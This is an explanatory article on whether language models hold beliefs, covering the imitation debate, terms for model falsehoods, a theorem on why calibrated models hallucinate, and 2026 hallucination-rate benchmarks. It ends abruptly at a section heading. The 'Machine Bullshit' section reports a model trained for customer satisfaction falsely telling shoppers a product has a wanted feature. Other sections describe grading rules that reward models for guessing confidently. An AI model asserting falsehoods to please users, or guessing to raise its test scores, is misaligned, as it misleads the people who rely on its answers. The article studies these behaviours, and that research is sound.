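# Do Language Models Believe Anything? Imitation, Hallucination and the Evidence for Stable Beliefs

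## What does it mean to say that a language model imitates?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text and generates text by sampling from them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Developers first train these models to predict a very large body of human writing, and the resulting systems can hold a conversation, translate, write software and answer questions on most subjects. They also sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts. In 2023 Google's chatbot Bard falsely claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first pictures of planets outside the solar system. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) lists this error alongside invented legal cases, academic papers and biographies.

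Errors of this kind have contributed to a long argument about how to interpret a model's statements. According to the imitation claim, the statements are best explained as the model reproducing patterns of human text without expressing beliefs. Opponents answer that a system can learn a good deal about the world while learning to imitate people who write about it.

### Predicting the next token

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, each a word or part of a word. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the debates, describes the model's basic operation as computing P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far.

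Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign "Canberra" a probability of 0.80, "Sydney" 0.12, "a" 0.05 and "Melbourne" 0.03. (These figures are invented, and a real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, most with a probability near zero.) To write, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Here it would draw "Sydney" about twelve times in a hundred. A setting called temperature, T, changes the odds. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, "Canberra" rises to 0.97 and "Sydney" falls to 0.02. The same network can therefore appear hesitant or certain about the capital, depending on a setting that the user may be able to change.

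The 0.80 is the chance that a word comes next, which differs from the chance that Canberra is the capital. The token "a", for example, might begin "a planned city", in which case its 0.05 doesn't count against Canberra being the capital. Inferring a degree of belief from these numbers therefore requires some way to convert the probabilities of words into probabilities of claims.

The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the list with information from other tokens in the text. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the model link "it" to "class". The numbers the network computes in these layers are called activations, and researchers search them for anything that might work like a belief.

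Pretraining, the first stage of training, sets the strengths of the network's connections, known as weights. At every position in the training text, the training program computes a loss, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In the example, the loss is 0.22 if that token is "Canberra" and 2.12 if it is "Sydney". An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over what may be trillions of words from websites, books and other sources. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true, so a web page that gets the capital wrong moves the weights towards its own wording, just as a correct page does.

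The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or converse. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes a simple way to make it converse. The training text contains many plays and film scripts, where an answer usually follows a question. So the developer puts a hidden preamble before the user's words. The preamble introduces a conversation between a human and BOT, a clever and knowledgeable AI agent, and includes a couple of sample exchanges. When the user asks which country lies south of Rwanda, a likely continuation is a line in which BOT names Burundi.

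Post-training builds such a character into the weights. Developers train the base model further on example conversations, and then on responses that people have ranked, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless ones. The leading models also go through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs, such as correct answers to mathematics problems, more likely. They learn to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The resulting default speaker is the Assistant. "Imitation" is a fair description of pretraining, but it is harder to say how much of the finished model it describes, because rewards for correct answers can favour outputs that no human text contained.

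### Three strengths of the imitation claim

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known and strongest version of the claim in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They called a language model a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance), a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning. Their main argument is that a language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contain only forms, so the model has nothing to learn the meanings from.

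Bender and colleagues also argue that a language model's output seems to make sense because readers supply the coherence themselves. People understand each other by working out what the speaker believes and intends, and they do the same with any text in a language they know, whoever or whatever produced it. As an example, Bender and colleagues print a passage in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, continues a set of questions about the Russian mercenary firm Wagner with a detailed career history of its leader. They add that models had passed tests of language understanding by exploiting accidental cues in the questions. That evidence concerns systems several generations old and shows little about current ones. The argument from form does not depend on those systems, since it would apply to a model of any size whose only contact with the world was text.

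A milder version of the claim attributes beliefs to the characters a model produces. A novelist who has no doubt that the earth is round can write a convincing flat-earther, and within the book that character does believe the earth is flat. On this view, a model likewise produces personas, characters with traits and opinions, and the Assistant is the one it produces most often. A sincere-sounding statement then expresses what the persona believes, and whether the network behind the persona believes anything is a separate question.

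Shanahan's script can be read this way, although he did not grant beliefs to BOT. He treated the network and the dialogue system separately. He considered it a category mistake to credit the bare network with belief, because knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow certain words is no more knowledge of African geography than knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" is knowledge of stars. He thought the dialogue system could in principle have beliefs, but a simple one like BOT cannot check its words against the world or debate them with other speakers. He did not rule out that a richer system might one day have beliefs.

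On the weakest version of the claim that language models imitate, training began with imitation, but the model acquired knowledge along the way. Predicting text about Australia well may require encoding something about Australia. Millière and Buckner defend this possibility by criticising what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that because a system learned by predicting tokens, it only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. People who make this inference overlook post-training and mistake the training objective for a full account of what the system does. Models memorise some passages word for word, but they aren't giant look-up tables, because their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that isn't in their training data. Millière and Buckner accept that sceptics have a better argument, that a model may only fill in between familiar examples and fail beyond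 them, and that failures after trivial rewording are evidence for this.

Shanahan had rejected the appeal to hidden mechanisms. He argued that whatever emerges inside the network cannot be sensitive to truth, because the network cannot check its words against anything outside text. Millière and Buckner report a reply by Mollo and Millière, who argue that when people rank answers partly by factual accuracy, post-training selects for internal states that help produce accurate answers, which gives those states the function of tracking the world. This reply depends on raters rewarding accuracy, because if they prefer pleasing answers to accurate ones, post-training would select for states that help produce pleasing answers instead.

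Put as predictions, the three versions come apart.

| Version of the claim | Errors | Consistency | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recombines text without meaning | follow the wording that is common in the training text | goes only as far as that text agrees with itself; rewording a question can easily change the answer | carry information about words and their company, none about what the words describe |
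| The model plays characters who have beliefs | suit the speaker: an ignorant character gives ignorant answers | holds within a character and breaks between characters | encode who is speaking and what that speaker would hold true |
| The model learned by imitation and acquired knowledge | cluster where training gave little or wrong information | holds across wordings and tasks, and extends to what follows from a fact | encode the fact itself, and altering them alters the answer |

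A single wrong answer rarely shows whether a model is recombining text, playing a character or expressing a belief. Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Many people have written this, so a system that recombines text would sometimes repeat it. A character with poor geography would say it too, and a system that acquires beliefs could have picked up a common misconception. Experiments are more informative when they change one thing at a time: the phrasing of the question, the character who answers it, or the model's activations as it answers. But no finding about activations alone would persuade someone who agrees with Shanahan that belief needs contact with a world outside text.

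### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

Researchers do not agree on what to call the falsehoods either, and the possible terms carry assumptions about what causes them. The usual term, "hallucination", generally means a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence, but researchers use it loosely. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors, of whom 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, such as "I don't know", and four said that their own work had done so.

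Psychiatrists use "hallucination" for sensory experience without an external stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) point out in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that the word fits language models poorly, because a model that invents a court case has not misperceived one. They recommend "confabulation", the clinical term for producing false details without recognising them as false. Doctors see it in dementia and in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. Smith and colleagues favour the word partly because it does not imply consciousness. But people who confabulate typically believe that their memories are accurate, as *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) notes, so the medical sense conflicts with the imitation claim, which denies that a language model believes anything.

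Engineers have since given "confabulation" conflicting technical senses. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the word only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. This definition excludes errors that a model repeats every time because its training data contained them. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) follows this usage and treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable underlying belief.

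Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense to Farquhar and colleagues, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. For Kim and colleagues, a confabulation is a confident error that no paraphrase, change of instruction or sampling setting corrects. If any of these produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after the people who say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's. The sotorasib error is a confabulation by Farquhar's definition but would be a semantic illusion by Kim's, so the two papers' rates of confabulation can't be compared.

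Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argued for calling ChatGPT's output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. They called it hard bullshit if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, and soft bullshit if not. They concluded that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, since it has no concern for truth. The label applies to its true statements as much as to its false ones.

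Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, doubted that something without a mind can be indifferent to anything, or even count as saying anything. She proposed a definition that does not require a mind, under which a model bullshits when it answers a fact-seeking prompt with a claim it has not first assessed for truth. A model can avoid bullshitting in this sense. In October 2023, ChatGPT answered her prompt about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond with a cheerful account of the accident that included photographers. In November, it answered the same prompt by saying that no such incident was on record. Fisher took this to suggest that the system had begun to check its possible outputs, though two replies cannot establish what had changed.

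Others object to the word "bullshit". Gunkel and Coghlan, in a 2025 paper discussed in *Hallucinating with AI*, point out that it is as anthropomorphic as the terms it was meant to replace, and they think "hallucinate" and "confabulation" are better metaphors. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that the charge of bullshit is incoherent in its broader aims and harms education by obscuring useful ways of working with the technology.

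Lying differs from all of these because a liar believes a claim is false and states it to make someone else believe it. As a working definition, a belief is a state that represents something as true and guides what its holder says and does, though theories differ over what else a belief requires. A model with no beliefs therefore cannot lie, and it cannot confabulate in the full medical sense. It could still bullshit, at least as Hicks or Fisher defines the word.

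Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure these distinctions in *Machine Bullshit*. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and treat the probability p it assigns to a statement being true as its internal belief. They then record whether the model asserts the statement (y = 1) or denies it (y = 0) when talking to a user. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between p and y over many statements. When r is near +1, the model says what it "believes", and its falsehoods are honest mistakes. When r is near −1, it systematically says the opposite, which is lying. When r is near zero, its claims are nearly unrelated to its beliefs, and the index approaches 1.

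In one experiment, Liang and colleagues put a small model, Llama-3-8b, in the role of a shopping assistant and varied the information it had about the cheapest product. Before further training, the model claimed that the product had the feature the customer wanted in 11.8% of cases where its information showed otherwise, and in 20.9% of cases where it had no information. After reinforcement learning that rewarded customer satisfaction, these figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%. The researchers found that the training had weakened the model's tendency to report the facts more than its grasp of them.

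That is good evidence that a model's assertions can differ from its answers to direct questions, but weaker evidence about belief. The p in the formula is again the probability of a word, in this case the first token of a multiple-choice answer. A network that had learned to imitate a pushy salesman when selling and a careful candidate when taking an exam would produce the same numbers.

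## Why does a model trained to predict text state falsehoods?

Some of a model's falsehoods are copies of errors in its training text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if the training text makes it likely. It tested the language models of the time with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories. GPT-3 answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction. With the most favourable prompt, 58% of its answers were truthful, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. These figures count "No comment" as truthful. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

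Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues had expected this, since a larger model learns more accurately what people tend to write, including superstitions. But they had also thrown out many questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, so the remaining ones might have exploited some quirk of that model. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better on these questions. Larger models also did worse on the original questions in the GPT-Neo/J family, which they had not used to select questions. Both results suggest that the misconceptions, rather than the form of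 the questions, caused most of the errors.

The decline has since disappeared. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, reported that the highest scores now often went to the most capable models. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level at choosing between one true and one false answer. Even base models seemed to improve with size, though they scored well below post-trained models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training removes many copied errors. However, *Judging by the Cover* reports that a simple classifier can tell the true answers in this two-answer format from the false ones without seeing the question, using surface cues such as length, hedging and negation.

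Copying also leaves a great deal unexplained. When a chatbot invents a court case, nobody has written about that case before.

### Why error-free text would not be enough

A model trained only on true text would still learn that people write sentences such as "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday". *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses a sentence of this kind to show how accurate prediction can lead to false statements. People often post such sentences, so the model has to assign them some probability to predict text well. But if it uses the same probabilities to write one from scratch, the result will almost certainly be false.

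Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved a general version of this observation in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). They showed that a model that does badly at recognising true statements, which looks easier than writing them, must also write false ones.

The theorem concerns a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts (V) and texts that contain errors (E). The sizes of these sets are |V| and |E|. The training text follows a probability distribution p that gives no probability to texts in E. The model has its own distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to texts in E.

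Now imagine a test in which each text is equally likely to be valid or an error. Valid texts are drawn according to p, and errors are drawn uniformly at random from E. The task is to say whether each text is valid. Any language model can do this by labelling a text valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. Its misclassification rate, err_iiv (for "is it valid?"), is the proportion of texts it labels wrongly.

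Suppose the model accepts k errors as valid. The examiner shows each error with probability 1/(2|E|), so these mistakes add k/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate. The model accepted these texts because it gives each a probability above 1/|E|. When it writes, it therefore produces them at least k/|E| of the time, which is twice what they added to the misclassification rate.

The model can also reject a valid text. Let q be the total probability that the training distribution gives to the texts the model rejects. The examiner draws from that distribution half the time, so these mistakes add q/2. Let δ be the difference between q and the total probability that the model gives to the same texts. The model then produces rejected texts at least q − δ of the time. At most |V| of the rejected texts are valid, and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they make up at most |V|/|E|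 of its output. At least q − δ − |V|/|E| of the output therefore consists of errors that the model would reject.

Adding the two amounts of error gives k/|E| + q − |V|/|E| − δ. The misclassification rate was k/(2|E|) + q/2, exactly half of the first two terms, so

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

For example, a question about the birthday of a person whom the training text never mentions has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose that people who write about this person always give the date. A model with no information about the date might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It then rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the examiner's examples, so the model misclassifies half of them. Here δ is zero, and the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 2/364, or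 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. The theorem allows for this through δ, which would be 1 for such a model and would cancel the rest of the bound. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the text, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the total probability the model gave to the texts it accepts were too low, scaling up their probabilities would lower the loss, so training would tend to do this. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 fit this account. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning made it less so.

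### Facts that appear only once

The theorem is of little use until we know how often a model will fail to recognise a true statement, which depends on the kind of fact. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic and apply them to new sums. But no rule determines that Stephen King's *The Shining* came out in 1977 (an example from *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, 2026), so the model has to see that fact in its training text. For arbitrary facts like this, we can use the training text to estimate how many are missing from it.

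Suppose that the training text states people's birthdays 1,000 times, and that 200 of these statements are the only one about the person concerned. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include that person's birthday. The next birthday statement that somebody writes therefore has about a 20% chance of concerning a person whose birthday is missing from the text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

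If users then ask a base model about birthdays in the same proportions, about 20% of their questions are about birthdays missing from the text. A calibrated model guesses at these and is wrong 364 times in 365, so about 19.9% of all its answers are wrong. The model may have memorised the 200 birthdays that appear once, so those aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong. Their number indicates how many other people the text leaves out.

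Kalai and Vempala proved the first version of this result, which covered neither questions nor abstentions. In the 2026 version by Kalai and colleagues, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact appearing only once, and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question (or the smallest such number, if it varies). With N = 1,000, the third term is about 2.4, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a sample as small as the one above. With ten million statements, two million of them unique, and a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum is about 15%.

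Adding plenty of "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough to stop a model from stating falsehoods. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows why, using a model that memorises every birthday it has seen. For anyone else, the model says "I don't know" as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks a date at random. This model is calibrated, and its error rate is close to the minimum the theorem allows. It has learned how often people decline to answer, which depends on what those people knew and not on which birthdays are missing from its own training data.

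In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on models small enough to control completely. Each training example listed a film's actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and the models predicted each item from the one before it. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The rate stayed below that share, which is consistent with the theory because the models also became less well calibrated. Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, in experiments that included larger models trained on short biographies. The paper is good evidence that the frequency of facts affects hallucination, but the data were artificial and the researchers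 decided how often each fact appeared.

The proof holds whatever goes on inside the model. Kalai and Vempala noted that even an ideal, superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately. An invented birthday is poor evidence for the strong imitation claim, that a model recombines text without reference to meaning, because a base model with a great deal of knowledge about the world would invent birthdays too.

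### Why post-training does not remove the problem

According to the theorem, hallucination follows from being calibrated to text, which post-training can change. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint that preceded the *Nature* paper, that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. They concluded that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. In a talk on the theorem, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

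Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucination on how developers grade models. Most tests report accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, and count "I don't know" as a wrong answer. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and declining earns none. Guessing would score higher even with a 1% chance. But if the test deducts 3 points for each error, guessing earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so declining is better. In general, if the test deducts L points for an error, guessing scores higher than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

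Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (programming problems). Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but its grading instructions suggested that an unhelpful "I don't know" might score below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they state falsehoods. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini looks slightly better. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong and declined 2.6%, whereas GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. If one point were deducted for each error, o4-mini would score −56 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini −5. When told to make its best guess and that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the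 questions and was also more accurate than o4-mini, by 21.8% to 20.2%.

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", test questions that include the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. They tried this in February 2026 with SimpleQA and four leading models. They also gave each model a simple hallucination check, in which it answered each question twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. They wanted to know whether a developer who looked only at the scores would adopt this check.

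On ordinary questions with no stated rubric, the check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who went by accuracy would reject it. The researchers then stated penalties for errors of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points, worded as the equivalent partial credit for declining to answer. The table gives average scores per question, without and then with the check.

| Model | No rubric stated, scored by accuracy | Penalty of 0 stated | Penalty of 1 stated |
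|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a stated rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 0, though, the researchers used a different check, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and did not decline to answer. The small gains at that penalty therefore don't show that abstaining can raise a model's score when only accuracy counts.

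Much of the benefit came simply from penalising errors. When the researchers subtracted a point for each error on the ordinary questions without telling the models, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Telling the models about the penalty also had an effect. Without the check, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when it wasn't told about the penalty and 0.22 when it was.

The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. This suggests that they were overconfident even when the instructions stated the penalty for a mistake. To do well on such a test, a model needs some usable signal of how likely it is to be right, and the incentive argument assumes that it has one.

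The experiment shows which methods a scoring rule favours, but not that accuracy tests made the models hallucinate in the first place. To show that, someone would have to develop the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results. Kalai and colleagues argue, plausibly, that scores influence a developer's choice of data, architecture and algorithms. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers would encourage guessing more directly. But GPT-5-mini declined most of the SimpleQA questions even though the usual tests gave no credit for declining, so developers can evidently accept a lower accuracy score when they want fewer errors.

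Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics also differ from ordinary use, because people seldom say how sure they want a model to be. A model that declines more often when a prompt mentions penalties may not do the same when a patient asks about a drug.

### Errors that missing facts do not explain

Some of the theorem's assumptions make hallucination look rarer than it is. It assumes error-free training text and users who ask questions in the same proportions as that text. Relaxing either assumption should raise the error rate. Other assumptions may exaggerate the problem. The result about facts seen once assumes that each answer is independent of the others, but many real facts give clues about one another, so a model can often do better than a random guess. The theorem also counts a response with any falsehood as an error, so a long biography with one wrong date counts the same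 as a wholly invented one.

The result about facts seen once does not easily explain invented references. Most books and articles appear many times in the training text, in catalogues, on authors' websites and in other people's bibliographies, so the result predicts few errors about them. Yet made-up references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models make these errors because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

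"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains mistakes in counting letters in a similar way. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of the letters aren't separate in its input. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. The paper's main inequality covers these cases, since a model that can't tell true statements from false ones has a high misclassification rate, whatever the cause. But the inequality only links misclassifying statements to generating false ones, and the explanation for both comes from the tokens or from the way the network stores titles.

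The theory is weakest at explaining why a model contradicts a document it has been given. Kalai and Vempala saw no clear statistical reason why this must happen, because a system could compare its output with the document and discard whatever doesn't match. Web search, which also gives a model text to check its output against, reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. Grading on accuracy still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful, and search doesn't help a model count letters.

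*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) studied errors that models make even though they have the relevant facts. The researchers paired similar scientists and wrote a description that fitted both, plus one detail that ruled one of them out. In a simplified example, the model has to choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. The researchers put 2,925 such questions to models from four companies, with web search turned off. They also asked about each decisive detail directly, once for each scientist, to check whether the model had the facts.

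Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Missing knowledge explained only some of these errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low-reasoning setting, chose the wrong scientist in 23.9% of cases, and in 61% of those it had answered both direct questions correctly. Cases where both direct answers were wrong made up at most 5.5% of any model's errors. When the researchers put the two scientists' profiles into the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and setting made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

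These results suggest that a model can have a fact without using it everywhere. If knowledge has to hold across wordings and tasks, many of these models had it only in part. More reasoning narrowed the gap for some of them. Claude's error rate fell from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%, but GPT-5.2's fell only from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini's rose slightly.

In a second test, the prompt contained the decisive information, so the models didn't need any fact missing from their training text to answer correctly. Hu and colleagues based the test on the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. On 500 everyday choices of this type, error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

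Hu and colleagues think that common associations override the detail that matters. For example, short distances usually go with walking, and special relativity usually goes with Einstein. In their mathematical model, the more frequent association prevails, but the basic version assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative odds of the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They also couldn't measure how often the associations occur in the companies' training data. Their own test contradicted the simplest version of the idea, that models default to famous names, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. They conclude that any shortcut must involve particular links, such as the one between a scientist and a prize or a university. Gemini's low error rates may be misleading because Gemini helped write the questions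 about scientists.

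## How often do current models make things up?

In 2026, testers reported hallucination rates from 5% to about 86% for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) measured the 5% in *HalluWorld*, using questions about small simulated worlds described in the prompt. *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026*, a blog post by the software vendor CodingFleet, gives 9.3% on a test by the company Vectara, in which models summarise documents. The 86% follows from results by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, on questions that a model has to answer from memory.

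The tests can also rank the same two models differently. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better than GPT-5.5 on Vectara's test, with a hallucination rate of 5.5%. It did much worse than GPT-5.5 in the simulated worlds, at 21.5%, although there it answered without the reasoning step that GPT-5.5 used.

How often models make things up depends a lot on how obscure the questions are. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models what they knew about thousands of people, tools and other named things, and invited them to reply "unknown". On average, 92% of the models could state a specific, correct fact about a well-known machine-learning method, but only 12% could do so for a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The rest declined or made something up, so these aren't hallucination rates, but questions about medallists give models far more opportunities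 to invent something than questions about well-known methods do.

A model with web search could look the medallist up, and this kind of access can matter a lot. When Hu and colleagues asked models questions about scientists with the relevant profiles in the prompt, most of the models made no errors.

### What the rate is a share of

Even on identical questions, the hallucination rate depends on which denominator the tester uses. As a made-up example, suppose a cautious model and a bold model are each given the same 100 questions.

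| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 75 |
| Wrong | 10 | 15 |
| Declined | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 10% | 15% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 25% | 17% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 14% | 60% |

The cautious model states fewer falsehoods in total. But it also answers fewer questions correctly, so users have more reason to doubt the answers it does give. Dividing each model's false answers by the number of questions it didn't answer correctly shows that the bold model usually states a falsehood in those cases, while the cautious one usually declines.

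A test that required an answer to every question would heavily favour the bold model. If both models had to guess at the questions they declined, and one guess in ten was right, the cautious model would give 64 wrong answers in total and the bold one 24.

### The strongest models of late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The company also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer scores minus one point and a refusal scores zero.

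The table shows results per 100 questions. The counts of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the company's rounded figures, so they could be off by about one. The Gemini and Opus results come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, dated 28 October 2026. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. "Max" and "high" refer to how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
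|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Fable, which means it gave at least 12 wrong answers per 100 questions.

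Roughly one in eight of Fable's answers was wrong, even though its hallucination rate is 57%. The rate is high because Fable seldom declines to answer, and it has the best net score, 67, because it so often knows the answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the board, 8%. A model that knows little can still have a low rate if it declines to answer.

The rate also changes with the reasoning setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% with high reasoning and 4% with medium. CodingFleet also reports a two- to threefold increase with reasoning in all the model families it compared.

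The choice of questions had a large effect on one model's hallucination rate. On the first version of the test, in September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* reported a rate of 15% for Argon and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and revised some that were ambiguous or mistaken. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, to 50%, but Argon's fell to 4%. This may be because a cautious model makes so few errors that a handful of faulty questions can account for many of them.

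In the September results, a cautious model and a bold one also earned almost the same net score. Argon got 50 of every 100 questions right and 7 or 8 wrong, for a score of 42. GPT-6 Astra got 63 right and about 19 wrong, for a score of 43. Someone who checks every answer might prefer Astra, but Argon is probably better for someone who can't check.

Anthropic describes a similar tradeoff in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.1. When asked factual questions without access to outside sources, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

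### Errors about a world in the prompt

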